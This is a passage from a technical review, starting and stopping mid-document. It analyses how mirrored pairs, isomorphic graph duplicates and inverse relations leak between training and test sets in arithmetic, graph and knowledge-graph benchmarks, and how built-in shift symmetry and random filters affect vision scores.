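| x × y | 3,000 | 35.3% | 31.6% | 5% |
| x × y | 4,000 | 59.9% | 42.1% | 31% |
| x² + y² + x + y | 4,000 | 98.6% | 42.1% | 98% |
| x² + xy + y² | 7,000 | 93.2% | 73.6% | 74% |
| x² + xy + y² | 8,000 | 97.4% | 84.2% | 84% |

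The addition run with 3,000 pairs had almost certainly learned little beyond the swap. The last two rows are harder to interpret. Even with a score of 93.2%, the network may have been wrong on about a quarter of the new pairs. Since this transformer is not exactly symmetric, it may also have gotten some covered pairs wrong, in which case its accuracy on new pairs was higher than the table indicates. Determining this would require separate scores for covered and new pairs.

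Park and colleagues also tried adding the swapped copy of every pair during training. This often made grokking happen earlier. With 4,000 pairs, multiplication, which had never grokked without the swapped copies, did so after about 31,000 steps. But addition grokked later with the same number of pairs, after about 31,700 steps instead of 15,400.

Many of the swapped copies this method adds to the training set are also held-out pairs, so if they stay in the test set, the network trains on part of its own test. With 3,000 pairs, the extra copies raised the final accuracy on addition from 33.5% to 53.1%. If the test set still contained the swapped copies, 31.6 of those 53.1 points came from pairs the network had trained on, and its accuracy on new pairs was about 32%.

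### When do networks learn the swap?

Not every transformer shows an early plateau. Tan and Huang (2023), in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, expected a network to learn the easy fact that a + b = b + a before it learned to add. They trained a one-layer transformer with learned position codes on 30% of the table for addition modulo 113. Throughout training they ran an "abelian test", which measures how often the network gives the same answer to a + b and b + a for the pairs in its training set. But the network did not follow the rule, even on the training data, until it grokked.

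Once a network has fitted its training pairs, this test is nearly the same as measuring its accuracy on the swapped versions of those pairs. A network that has only memorised the training set will still score at least about 31%, because for that share of training pairs the swapped version is either also in the training set or identical to the original.

The result seems to conflict with the plateau at almost 0.5 in Lieberum's runs. Position codes let a transformer treat the two orders differently, and how long it does so appears to vary with the set-up. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's results for modulo 113 and modulo 61, described earlier, also differed in this respect.

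Tan and Huang then added random noise to the lists that represent the numbers, and the network began to treat a + b and b + a alike right after it had fitted the training set. Grokking also came sooner. In another experiment, they penalised the network directly for any difference between its outputs for a + b and b + a, which worked even better. They conclude that the noise helps because it leads the network to learn commutativity. Hwang and Park argue more generally that acquiring the symmetries of a task drives grokking.

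The penalty experiment is better evidence than the timing. A network with perfect accuracy must give the same answer for both orders of the inputs, so agreement would rise during grokking whatever caused it. But the penalty also gives the network extra information by tying its output for an unseen order to its output for the same pair in the order it was trained on. This extends the known part of the table from 30% to about 51%, so some of the speed-up may come from having more data.

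However, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan compared splits and found that having both orders of a pair in the training set made little difference to when generalization began. The two findings are compatible if the extra information helps mainly before a network has learned to apply the answer for one order to the other.

### Agreement between orders and agreement between equal sums

Any network that adds correctly passes a commutativity check, so Kvinge and colleagues compared two kinds of agreement. Symmetric consistency is the fraction of mirror pairs, such as 17 + 48 and 48 + 17, for which the network gives the same answer, right or wrong. Equal-value consistency is the corresponding fraction for pairs that share only their correct answer, such as 17 + 48 and 20 + 45. They drew both kinds of pairs from the test set, so neither order of a mirror pair was in the training data and the network could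 not have been copying a stored answer.

Both measures started high, because an untrained network tends to give one answer to everything. Both then dropped, but equal-value consistency dropped much further. As the network learned, symmetric consistency recovered sooner, and in the end both were close to 1. The gap suggests that the network can match 17 + 48 with 48 + 17 without computing the sum. In a network with the swap built in, only equal-value consistency would be evidence of what it had learned.

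Kvinge and colleagues found a similar gap inside the networks. The activations for the two orders of a pair were more alike than the activations for different pairs with the same answer. But in a transformer, some of this resemblance comes from the design, because both orders use the same lists of values.

In their test on a number left out of training, described earlier, agreement between the two orders stayed above chance. The networks did worse on a similar test for zero, where none of them reliably treated adding zero to an unfamiliar number as leaving it unchanged. The researchers consider each of their commutativity tests relatively weak evidence on its own.

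### Removing the mirror images

Removing the mirror images from the data shows more directly how much they contribute. Salah and Yevick (2024), in *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry*, tried this for addition modulo 53. Their MLP receives two one-hot vectors joined end to end, so it has no built-in swap symmetry. When trained on half of the full addition table, the network grokked. They then kept only the sums i + j in which j is at least as large as i. Test accuracy peaked at 0.85, and changing the activation function or adding a third layer made little difference.

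Removing the mirror images also cut the table from 2,809 pairs to 1,431, and the training set from about 1,400 pairs to about 715, so it would be wrong to conclude that mirror images had supplied the missing 15 points. Salah and Yevick ran two controls. In one, they raised the modulus to 75, which brought the reduced table up to 2,850 pairs. Accuracy rose substantially but did not reach 1. In the other, they kept the modulus at 53 and trained on 80% of the reduced table, and the network generalized.

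The number of distinct pairs, ignoring order, helps explain these results. In the original experiment, a random half of the full table contained about 1,060 distinct pairs. The reduced table left 715 for training, and raising the training share to 80% increased this to 1,145. So the network recovered when it had about as many distinct pairs to learn from as in the original experiment, even though no test pair had a mirror image in the training set. The first control matched the original number of training examples, but those examples covered half of all distinct pairs instead of three quarters.

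The way Salah and Yevick removed the mirror images creates another difficulty. If the second number is never smaller than the first, 0 appears in second place only in 0 + 0, and 52 appears in first place only in 52 + 52. Their network has separate weights for each place, so some of those weights get almost no training. Choosing at random which order of each pair to keep would have avoided this. Still, every pair in the test that gave 0.85 was new, so the network must have learned something that works without mirror images.

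An earlier study, *Arithmetic addition of two integers by deep image classification networks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), had used random selection. It trained convolutional networks on pictures of sums such as "6+19", labelled with the total. The addition was ordinary, not modular, and nothing in the networks' design made them treat 6+19 and 19+6 alike. The first experiment put one order of each pair in the training set and the other in the test set. With 90,000 pictures, accuracy on the reversed sums was almost 100%, and the researchers concluded that the networks had learned the commutative law.

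That conclusion doesn't follow, since a network that had learned to add would score just as well. Two details suggest that the networks were doing more than swapping. First, Liu and colleagues had also kept every sum of the form n + n out of training. Such a sum has no separate mirror image, yet once the set had at least 900 pictures, the networks got all of these sums right except the smallest and the largest, whose totals never occurred in training. Second, in one trial with 10,000 pictures, the network got every training picture right but made 30 errors on reversed sums, all of them near 0 + 0. A symmetric lookup would have made none. The errors fell where few training pictures share the same total, as one would expect from a network learning to calculate totals.

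The second experiment used an orbit-disjoint split, which withheld n + m and m + n together. With numbers up to 9, the networks got no withheld pair right. With numbers up to 29, they needed 86% of the 900 pictures for training to get more than 90% of the test pictures right. With numbers up to 299, they needed only 20% of the 90,000 pictures. When the researchers split the largest set completely at random, 15% was enough. So mirror images may have made the task somewhat easier, but the networks did well without them.

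Liu and colleagues also withheld some numbers from training entirely, as Kvinge and colleagues later did with abstract symbols. Pictures make this test easier, because an unfamiliar number consists of familiar digits. When the researchers withheld a single number, the networks got every sum containing it right. When they withheld 33 to 37 and 62 to 68, the network made a few errors, and most of these answers were 10 too low. For 66 + 65, it gave 121 a probability of 55% and the correct answer, 131, 44%, which suggests that it had not fully learned to carry. When they withheld 60 to 69, the network failed altogether, probably because it had never seen a 6 in the tens place.

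## Graphs: renumbered copies and reversed links

A complete addition table contains every ordered pair, so anyone can calculate the share of covered test pairs in advance. Researchers collect graph datasets from chemistry, film databases or dictionaries, so they have to count how many test items are transformed copies of training items. The two common kinds of copy are whole graphs with their nodes in a different order and facts that link two things in reverse.

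### Isomorphic graphs get the same answer

In the graph of a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the links are chemical bonds. A computer has to number the nodes to store the graph, but the numbering is arbitrary. One file may list the oxygen atom of water as node 1, with links 1–2 and 1–3, while another lists it as node 2, with links 2–1 and 2–3. A graph with 15 nodes can be numbered in about 1.3 trillion ways. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the nodes of one turns it into the other.

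Renumbering a graph's nodes doesn't change the output a graph network computes for each node. To classify a whole graph, the network typically adds up these outputs and computes an answer from the total. The order of the nodes doesn't affect the sum, so isomorphic graphs get the same answer as each other, whatever the weights are.

The Weisfeiler-Lehman (WL) kernel, an older method, has the same symmetry. Every node starts with a label, such as its chemical element. In each round, the method replaces each node's label with a code for that label and those of the node's neighbours. After a few rounds, it counts how often each code occurs, and these counts are identical for isomorphic graphs. It classifies a new graph by comparing its counts with those of the training graphs.

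Some graphs that are not isomorphic also have identical counts. For example, every node has two neighbours in both a ring of six nodes and a pair of separate triangles. If the nodes carry no labels, neither the WL method nor an ordinary graph network can distinguish these graphs. A stored answer can therefore carry over even to a graph outside the training graph's orbit.

### Repeated graphs in 54 datasets

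Ivanov and colleagues searched 54 graph classification datasets for isomorphic copies. They report that in more than 80% of the datasets, at least a tenth of the graphs had a copy in the same dataset when any node and link labels were ignored. Their full table gives a slightly lower figure, 41 of 54, or 76%.

Copies are most common among small graphs. In one dataset of 2,250 graphs that average fewer than five nodes, all but five graphs had a copy. In the five datasets that average more than 100 nodes per graph, copies were rare or absent. Copies also occur because real molecules and real groups of actors make up only a small part of the possible graphs. There are 2,632,420 different graphs with just 15 nodes and 15 links, more than enough to avoid repeats if datasets drew on all of them.

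Many of these copies disappear when the node labels must also match. In MUTAG, a collection of 188 molecules, 42% have a copy if only the pattern of bonds matters, but 19% do if node labels are included. In AIDS, a collection of 2,000 molecules, the share falls from 63% to 2.7%. The lower figures are the relevant ones for a network that receives the atom types, because its symmetry doesn't force it to give the same answer for two molecules with the same skeleton but different atoms.

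To see how much a model could gain from the copies, Ivanov and colleagues built what they call a peering model. It overrides an existing classifier whenever a test graph is isomorphic to a training graph, giving the training graph's label instead. This is a symmetric lookup that uses a trained model, rather than a guess, for new items. The table shows the results for a neural network with the override applied only to graphs whose copies all had the same label. The first two columns of figures ignore node labels.

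| Dataset | Graphs with a copy | Graphs whose copies have conflicting labels | Network's accuracy | With copied labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 42.0% | 6.9% | 82.9% | 86.7% |
| COX2 | 60.6% | 20.6% | 82.0% | 83.8% |
| IMDB-BINARY | 57.9% | 31.8% | 73.7% | 75.6% |
| IMDB-MULTI | 80.8% | 74.7% | 50.1% | 52.2% |
| PROTEINS | 13.6% | 9.1% | 73.7% | 74.2% |
| AIDS | 63.0% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

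The largest gain in the study was for the WL kernel on MUTAG, where accuracy rose from 86.2% to 90.7%. From this, the paper concludes that repeated graphs can inflate accuracy by as much as 5 points.

That figure measures how much a model could still gain by copying labels. Estimating how much the copies had already raised its score requires its accuracy on new graphs. On COX2, the network got 87.2% of the repeated graphs right and 82.0% of all test graphs. If 50 to 60% of the test graphs had a copy in the training set, its accuracy on new graphs was between 74% and 77%, or five to eight points below the overall score. Some of that gap may exist because the repeated graphs are easier.

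### When copies have conflicting labels

IMDB-BINARY contains 1,000 small networks of actors, each labelled with one of two film genres. More than half of the graphs have a copy, yet the neural network did no better on the repeated graphs (0.733) than on the whole test set (0.737). The WL kernel scored 0.990 on the repeated graphs, although its overall score (0.734) was almost the same as the neural network's.

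Conflicting labels explain the network's result. Two groups of actors can have the same pattern of links and still belong to different genres, and 31.8% of the graphs in IMDB-BINARY have a copy with the other label. A symmetric model must give the same answer for every member of an orbit, so if three members belong to one genre and two to the other, it can get at most three of the five right. If two isomorphic graphs have opposite labels and only one is in the training set, a symmetric network that has fitted that graph must get the other wrong at test time, which is worse than guessing.

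The kernel's 0.990 was probably not measured on the same graphs as the network's 0.733. On the related dataset IMDB-MULTI, the kernel scored 0.953 on repeated graphs but only 0.502 overall. About 80% of the graphs in that dataset have a copy, so if the kernel had been right on 95% of them, its overall score would have been much higher. The kernel's scores on repeated graphs make sense if they cover only graphs whose copies all have the same label, which are about a quarter of IMDB-BINARY.

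The peering results allow a fairer comparison. Copying labels for the repeated graphs whose labels agreed raised the network's overall score on IMDB-BINARY by 1.9 points. These graphs make up about a quarter of the data, so the network must already have classified slightly over 90% of them correctly. Its average over all the repeated graphs was 0.733, so it must have scored below 60% on those with conflicting labels. So the network benefited from repeats when their labels agreed, but the conflicting labels cancelled the benefit.

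The overall score would therefore hardly change if the test set contained only new graphs. But a model can reuse stored answers without inflating its score if it loses about as much on conflicting copies as it gains on agreeing ones.

### Cleaned datasets and later checks

Ivanov and colleagues published cleaned versions of the datasets, which are also available in the PyTorch Geometric software library. They kept one graph from each orbit whose labels agree and removed every orbit with conflicting labels. IMDB-BINARY shrank from 1,000 graphs to 493, IMDB-MULTI from 1,500 to 321, and MUTAG from 188 to 135. Nothing remained of the SYNTHETIC dataset, because all 300 of its graphs have the same links and differ only in the numbers attached to their nodes.

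The cleaning ignores node labels, so it removes too many graphs for networks that use them. It removed 890 of the 2,000 molecules in the AIDS dataset, although only 54 have a copy when atom types must also match. Cleaning also leaves less training data. A lower score on a cleaned dataset therefore doesn't show by itself how much the copies inflated the original score.

More recent benchmarks still have this problem. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) found 2,491 inactive molecules in both the training and validation sets of a drug-discovery benchmark that covers 15 biological targets. A graph network that reads only the atoms and their bonds must give the same output for both copies of a molecule, even if the files number the atoms differently. The audit also found near copies, including 323 pairs of active molecules for a single target, with one molecule of each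 pair in each set. Symmetry doesn't guarantee the same output for near copies, though a network may well treat them alike.

*GraphInfer-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models draw inferences from graphs, removes duplicates before it splits the data. Its samples are small neighbourhoods from larger graphs. Each sample has its own node numbering, so the same neighbourhood can appear under different numbers. For tasks about a whole neighbourhood, the benchmark therefore identifies each sample by its set of node IDs from the original graph. In one of these tasks, this removed 780 samples from one source graph and 449 from another.

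This method detects when the same nodes have been renumbered, but not when two different neighbourhoods have the same pattern of links. A model can tell such neighbourhoods apart if it reads the text attached to the nodes, but not if it receives only the links. Testing a links-only network would therefore require the stricter isomorphism check that Ivanov and colleagues used.

### When the order of two things doesn't matter

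A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a head, a relation and a tail, such as (Paris, capital of, France). In link prediction, the test hides the head or tail of a held-out fact, and a model ranks every entity in the graph as a possible answer. Hits@1 is the share of questions for which the right answer ranks first, and Hits@10 is the share for which it ranks in the top ten. The usual scoring leaves out candidates that form another known fact, so ranking a second correct answer above the expected one doesn't lower a model's score.

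DistMult, a model from 2015, represents each entity and each relation by a list of numbers. Its score for a triple is

s(h, r, t) = h₁r₁t₁ + h₂r₂t₂ + … + hₙrₙtₙ.

Swapping h and t leaves every product unchanged, so a fact and its reverse always have the same score. *Knowledge Base Completion* (2017) calls the assumption that all relations are symmetric "clearly unrealistic".

The assumption is right for the relation "sibling of". Suppose Ann's list is (2, 1), Ben's is (1, 3) and the list for "sibling of" is (1, 1). The score of (Ann, sibling of, Ben) is 2·1·1 + 1·1·3 = 5, and the score of (Ben, sibling of, Ann) is also 5. If the training set contains the first fact, the model doesn't need to learn anything more to answer the second.

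DistMult also ranks candidates the same way in both directions. For the test query (Ben, sibling of, ?), it gives each candidate the same score as it would for (?, sibling of, Ben). Training on (Ann, sibling of, Ben) teaches the model to rank Ann first for (?, sibling of, Ben), so it also ranks her first for (Ben, sibling of, ?).

For "parent of", the assumption is wrong. Let Carol's list be (1, 2) and the list for "parent of" be (3, −1). The score of (Carol, parent of, Ann) is 1·3·2 + 2·(−1)·1 = 4, so (Ann, parent of, Carol) also scores 4. As *On Evaluating Embedding Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (2018) points out, a system that uses DistMult to add facts to a database must accept both or reject both, and either choice is a mistake.

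Link prediction tests rarely penalise this mistake. When the query is for Carol's child, every candidate fact has Carol as the head, so the false fact (Ann, parent of, Carol) is never ranked against the true one, (Carol, parent of, Ann). The error can only appear indirectly. If Carol's mother is Dora and the model has learned (Dora, parent of, Carol), it gives the false fact (Carol, parent of, Dora) the same high score. Dora may then rank above Ann as Carol's child, but Ann can still be in the top ten.

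### Inverse relations and the benchmarks they spoiled

Reversed facts also help models without built-in symmetry. WN18 is a benchmark based on WordNet, a dictionary that records how English word meanings relate to one another. It has separate relations for "has part" and "part of", so a random split can put (Europe, has part, Estonia) in the training set and (Estonia, part of, Europe) in the test set. A model that learns that the two relations are inverses can get the test answer by reversing the training fact.

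DistMult's symmetry doesn't provide this link, because the two relations have separate lists of numbers that the model has to learn to make the same. TransE, which is trained to bring h + r close to t, can instead represent an inverse relation by reversing the signs of r. The copying depends on a rule learned from the data, and any model flexible enough to represent that rule can use it.

Toutanova and Chen first reported the problem in 2015, in WN18 and in FB15k, a benchmark of general facts from the Freebase database. Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, reported leakage of 94% for WN18 and 81% for FB15k. Akrami, Saeef and colleagues (2020), in *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, counted only test facts whose reverse was in the training set, and found 93% for WN18 and 70% for FB15k.

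To test how well copying alone could score, Akrami and colleagues wrote a simple program that finds pairs of relations that are mostly the reverse of each other and answers test questions by reversing training facts. It reached 96.4% Hits@1 on WN18, where the best embedding model they tested (one that, like DistMult and TransE, learns a list of numbers for each entity) reached 94.6%. On FB15k the program scored 71.6%, compared with 73.8% for the best embedding model. A similar program from Dettmers and colleagues had scored 95.3% on WN18 and 65.8% on FB15k. Such a program uses no knowledge of geography or film and can answer a question only if the reversed fact is already available.

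DistMult's results on WN18 show that its symmetry both helps and hurts. Its Hits@10 was 93.5%, close to the 94.5% for ComplEx, an extension of DistMult that can represent one-way relations. But its Hits@1 was 75.2%, compared with 93.7% for ComplEx. One likely reason is the confusion between Ann and Dora described above, where a wrong candidate from the other direction ranks first while the right answer stays in the top ten.

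Toutanova and Chen repaired FB15k by keeping only one relation from each redundant pair and removing test facts if any training fact directly linked the same two entities. The repaired version is FB15k-237. Dettmers and colleagues repaired WN18 by keeping one relation from each inverse pair, which produced WN18RR.

Scores fell sharply. RotatE, one of the best models, had a Hits@1 of 94.4% on WN18 and 42.5% on WN18RR. The order of the models changed too. ComplEx had a higher Hits@10 than TransE on FB15k (83.2% against 62.4%) but a lower one on FB15k-237 (42.3% against 47.5%). Much of the apparent progress since TransE had come from reversed and duplicate facts. In 95% of the cases where DistMult ranked the right answer first on FB15k and TransE didn't, the training set contained a reversed or duplicate version of the fact.

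### What remains in WN18RR

WN18RR, the repaired version of WN18, still contains three relations that are their own inverses: "verb group", "similar to" and "derivationally related form". The last connects words such as "question" and "inquire" in both directions and accounts for most of the affected facts. Akrami and colleagues found that 1,052 of the 3,134 test facts, or 33.6%, still have their reverse in the training set. Their simple program scores 34.8% Hits@1 on WN18RR but only 1.1% on FB15k-237.

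In the same study, DistMult scored 29.1% on WN18RR, which is below both the simple program's score and the share of test facts that are mirrored. DistMult therefore can't have ranked the right answer first for every mirrored fact, despite its exact symmetry. Because that symmetry gives a mirrored test fact the same ranking as its corresponding training fact, DistMult must also have failed to rank the right answer first for some of those training facts. Dettmers and colleagues list a better DistMult result, 39%. If that version got all the mirrored facts right, it got only about 8% of the others right.

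Scores for individual relations show how much of the total comes from the symmetric ones. Allen, Balažević and Hospedales (2019), in *Interpreting Knowledge Graph Relation Representation from Word Embeddings*, give Hits@10 for nearly every relation in WN18RR. DistMult reached 96% on "derivationally related form" and 97% on "verb group", but only 19% on "hypernym", which links a word to a more general one and is the most common relation in the test set. Weighting each relation's score by its number of test facts gives the following totals.

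| Model | All test facts | Three symmetric relations (36% of facts) | Other relations (64%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 38% | 93% | 7% |
| DistMult | 51% | 96% | 26% |
| TuckER | 53% | 96% | 28% |
| MuRE | 57% | 97% | 35% |

The totals count the three test facts for "similar to" as correct, because Allen and colleagues omit that relation and describe its facts as trivial to predict. About two thirds of DistMult's correct answers come from the symmetric relations. The models differ little on those relations, so nearly all the information about their relative quality is in the last column.

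The table also shows that built-in symmetry isn't necessary for a high score on mirrored facts. TuckER and MuRE can score a fact and its reverse differently, yet they do as well as DistMult on the symmetric relations. They had many examples to learn from, because most of the symmetric facts in the training set appear in both directions. DistMult's symmetry also isn't the main reason for its low score on "hypernym", since TuckER gets only 20% on that relation and MuRE 28%.

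Allen and colleagues also tested whether the models could classify individual facts as true or false. DistMult accepted all the training facts they checked for both "derivationally related form" and "hypernym". Among held-out facts, it accepted 94% for "derivationally related form" and 2% for "hypernym", while MuRE accepted 22% for "hypernym". DistMult had stored the training facts of both relations, but most of the held-out facts for "derivationally related form" were reversed copies of stored ones.

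Akrami and colleagues argue that mirrored facts don't belong in a test, because when a database always records a symmetric relation in both directions, nobody needs to predict one direction from the other. They acknowledge that some real databases record only one direction for some facts, and that filling in the other is useful. But a simple rule can do this, and it gets 97.85% Hits@1 on the three symmetric relations in WN18RR.

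Removing the mirrored facts still wouldn't guarantee that the remaining score measures learned rules. Douglas, Simkin and colleagues (2021), in *What is Learned in Knowledge Graph Embeddings?*, trained TransE on a graph of 17 million Wikidata facts, then again with all 535 relations merged into one, which erased the difference between, say, "native language" and "work location". The mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, fell only from 0.43 to 0.36.

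The test was too easy because it compared each right answer with 500 entities drawn at random from 2.5 million. A question about which language someone speaks, for example, usually had only one language among the candidates. When Douglas and colleagues added more plausible wrong answers, the original model scored 0.13 and the model with merged relations scored 0.06. The relations mattered more in this harder test, but nearly half of the score still didn't depend on them.

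### Mirrored facts in newer benchmarks

*CoDEx* (Safavi and Koutra, 2020) introduced three knowledge graphs of different sizes, built from Wikidata. It removed inverse relations to prevent leakage but kept symmetric ones, including "sibling", "spouse" and "shares border with". Symmetric relations make up 17.5% of the facts in the small graph, 4.0% in the medium one and 3.3% in the large one. About 90% of the facts are in the training set, so when a symmetric fact appears in both directions and one is in the test set, the other is probably in the training set. Test facts whose reverse is in the training set could therefore make up to about 16% of the small test set, but only 3 or 4% of the other two.

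Researchers also continue to use WN18RR, although a third of its test facts remain mirrored. *KG20C & KG20C-QA* (2025) describes WN18RR and FB15k-237 as corrected versions that removed the leakage, and as standard tests for link prediction. For reversed links, the claim about leakage is fair for FB15k-237 but not for WN18RR.

*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) uses WN18RR to study how far a ranking of models applies beyond the benchmark. One experiment adds every fact from a larger WordNet graph to the training set, except the held-out facts, and checks that the enlarged set contains none of them. A reversed copy of a held-out fact would pass this check because it counts as a different triple. If the larger graph has a symmetric fact in both directions and only one direction is held out, the procedure adds the other to the training set.

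The same distinction matters for models that train on many knowledge graphs before being tested on others. *SEMMA* (2025) found that 30 of the 54 datasets used to test one such model, ULTRA, shared at least one fact with its training data. These shared facts are identical, so they help any model that can memorise. A symmetric model could also benefit from reversed copies, which a search for identical triples doesn't find.

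Some newer tools do look for reversed copies. Akrami and colleagues had already applied such a filter to YAGO3-10, a benchmark of facts mostly about people and places. They dropped each test fact with a symmetric relation if any training fact directly linked the same two entities. They also removed one of two nearly identical relations, whose overlap accounted for far more of the redundancy. Together, these changes reduced DistMult's Hits@10 from 65% to 29%.

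*KGATE* (2026), a software package for training models on knowledge graphs, automates this kind of filtering. One of its examples is protein interactions, which have no direction. If the test set contains the fact that protein A interacts with protein B, the software removes the reversed fact from the training set, along with any equivalent facts under a separate "reverse" relation. It still counts the removed facts as true when scoring answers, so a model isn't marked wrong for giving one.

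## Images and 3D shapes: shifts, rotations and untrained filters

Two photographs of a dog are almost never exact shifted copies of each other, so a symmetric lookup would gain very little on an ordinary image test, unlike on an addition table or a graph dataset. Built-in symmetry affects vision scores in other ways. The architecture may do part of the recognition even before training, and a test on shifted or rotated copies may measure only the built-in symmetry.

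### Convolution and pooling

A convolutional layer, which applies one small filter at every position of an image, is equivariant to shifts. Suppose the image is a row of six pixels with brightness 0, 0, 5, 2, 0, 0, whose ends join to form a ring. The filter subtracts each pixel's right-hand neighbour from it, and the network replaces negative results with zero. The output is 0, 0, 3, 2, 0, 0. If the bright spot moves one pixel to the right, the output becomes 0, 0, 0, 3, 2, 0, which is the old output moved one place to the right.

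Averaging the six outputs gives 5/6 in both cases. This step, called global average pooling, turns equivariance into invariance. A real network has many filters in several layers and bases its answer on the averages from the last layer, but the same argument holds for any filters, including random ones. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, point out that a network ending in fully connected layers, which have separate weights for each position, is not guaranteed to be invariant.

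Most networks also lose the guarantee earlier, because some layers keep only every second output to save computation. This is called a stride of two. In the example, keeping the first, third and fifth outputs gives 0, 3, 0 for the original image and 0, 0, 2 for the shifted one, so the averages are 1 and 2/3. A shift by two pixels would still leave the average unchanged. With five such layers in a row, the network is exactly invariant only to shifts by multiples of 32 pixels.

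Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, has the same weakness when it moves in steps of two. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) gives the example of a row of pixels with values 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Taking the larger value of each pair gives 1, 3, 5, but shifting the row by one pixel first gives 2, 4, 6, which is not a shifted version of 1, 3, 5.

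Image borders cause a separate problem because photographs don't wrap around at the edges. A filter at the edge needs pixels that don't exist, and networks usually fill the gap with zeros. According to *An Empirical Method to Quantify the Peripheral Performance Degradation in Deep Networks* (2020), this padding lets a network infer absolute position. Moving a camera also brings new content in at one side and removes some at the other. Later layers amplify these small differences and spread them across the image.

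Chaman and Dokmanić cite Azulay and Weiss's finding that shifting an image by one pixel can change a trained network's output with a probability of 30%. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, reduced the problem by slightly blurring each layer's output before discarding positions. Blurring makes the outputs for the original and shifted images similar but not identical, and replacing negative values with zero can then enlarge the remaining differences.

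Chaman and Dokmanić instead let the image determine which positions to keep. In the example, the two possible selections are 0, 3, 0 and 0, 2, 0 before the shift, and 0, 0, 2 and 0, 3, 0 after it. Always keeping the selection with the larger values gives an average of 1 both times. When images wrapped around at the edges, their networks gave every shifted copy of an image the same answer. This held on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

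Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and normally add a learned code for each patch's position, so they have no built-in shift symmetry either. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) describes a redesigned version that gives the same answer about 99% of the time when an image shifts by a fraction of a pixel and wraps around at the edges.

### Tests that an untrained network passes

Chaman and Dokmanić's networks are perfectly consistent under shifts "even before training". An untrained network can't recognise anything, but it makes the same guess for every shifted copy of a picture. A program that labels every picture "frog" is just as consistent. For an exactly invariant network, perfect consistency confirms that the programmers implemented the symmetry correctly, but it isn't evidence of how the network recognises objects or whether it does.

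Testing an exactly invariant network on shifted copies of the test pictures adds no information about its accuracy, because the network gives the same answer for every copy of a picture. With ten copies of each of 10,000 pictures, the 100,000 answers would give the same accuracy as the original 10,000.

The same test is informative for an ordinary network because the network can fail it. Training on shifted copies makes failure less likely, though Chaman and Dokmanić note that the improvement is limited to the kinds of image patterns in the training set. An ordinary network has to learn to be consistent, and what it learns may not extend to unfamiliar images.

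### How much accuracy comes without learned filters

A random-encoder control reruns an experiment with the part of the network that processes the input kept at its random starting weights, while training adjusts the rest. *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gilbert, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports this comparison on CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 10%. The last column of the table shows the random network's gain over guessing as a fraction of the learned network's gain.

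| Convolutional layers | Random filters | Learned filters | Share of the gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 68.1% | 97% |
| 2 | 74.6% | 83.3% | 88% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 89.3% | 82% |

The one-layer score of 68.1% is hardly any evidence that training found useful filters. The difference between learned and random filters is clear with three layers. Adding the third layer raised the score by six points with learned filters and by almost nothing with random ones.

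Gilbert and colleagues did train parts of these random networks, namely the final classifier and a scale and offset for the filter outputs, and they reported the best of several filter sizes and widths. But Xue and Roshan (2018), in *Image classification and retrieval with random depthwise signed convolutional neural networks*, trained only the final classifier and reached 76.4% on CIFAR-10 with a single layer of 100,000 random filters.

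Xue and Roshan use pictures divided into four quarters, each containing one object, to explain why this works. A random filter responds to a car the same way in any quarter, and averaging over the quarters removes the car's location, so two pictures of the same objects in different places get the same features. The classifier only has to learn which combinations of responses go with which category. When they expanded another training set with flipped and rotated copies of its pictures, accuracy didn't improve, apparently because the copies' features were already very similar to the originals'.

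How much a score with random filters shows depends on what else the researchers trained. *The Power of Linear Combinations* (2023) considers networks with frozen random filters followed by a learned 1×1 convolution, which mixes the filter outputs at each position. For two filters w₁ and w₂ and an image x,

c₁(w₁ ∗ x) + c₂(w₂ ∗ x) = (c₁w₁ + c₂w₂) ∗ x,

where ∗ stands for convolution. Learning the numbers c₁ and c₂ is thus equivalent to learning a new filter. Since a 3×3 filter for one colour channel has nine weights, nine random filters are almost always enough to build any other. A network with frozen filters can then learn its filters anyway.

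On ImageNet, random features account for much less of a trained network's accuracy. In *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features*, Amid, Anil and colleagues (2022) trained a linear classifier on the raw pixels, and it got 3.4% of test images right. The same kind of classifier scored 10.3% with 4,096 features from randomly initialized networks and 12.2% with 31,568. Guessing scores 0.1%, so the random features carry information, but a fully trained eight-layer network from 2014 already scored 57.5%.

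That network comes from *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* by Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), who also tried random filters in its lower layers. Accuracy dropped quickly with one or two random layers and was close to chance with three or more, even though they trained all the layers above. The version with three random layers never fitted its training data, so the problem may be the training settings rather than the features. Yosinski and colleagues suggest that other settings might do much better.

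Random features can help even without convolution. On CIFAR-10, Amid and colleagues found that random features from every architecture they tried beat the raw pixels, including those from a fully connected network with no filters or pooling. A random linear mixture of the pixels gave no benefit, so some of the gain must come from the non-linear steps that all these networks share. A small convolutional network gave the best features.

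### Locality is not a symmetry

Convolutional filters are also small, so each output of the first layer depends only on neighbouring pixels. This property, called locality, often comes with shift symmetry, but a layer can have either one without the other. A layer with a different small filter at each position is local but not equivariant to shifts. If a layer instead applies one image-sized filter at every position, with wrapping at the edges, it is equivariant to shifts even though each output can depend on the whole image.

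Locality helps because nearby pixels tend to belong to the same edge, wheel or eye. The random networks in the table have small filters, shared weights and pooling, so their 66.5% reflects the combined effect of all three, not just shift symmetry.

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built networks, called BagNets, that rely on locality and pooling to an extreme degree. A BagNet processes small patches of an image separately, computes how strongly each patch supports each of the 1,000 categories, and averages this evidence over the whole image. The average doesn't depend on how the patches are arranged.

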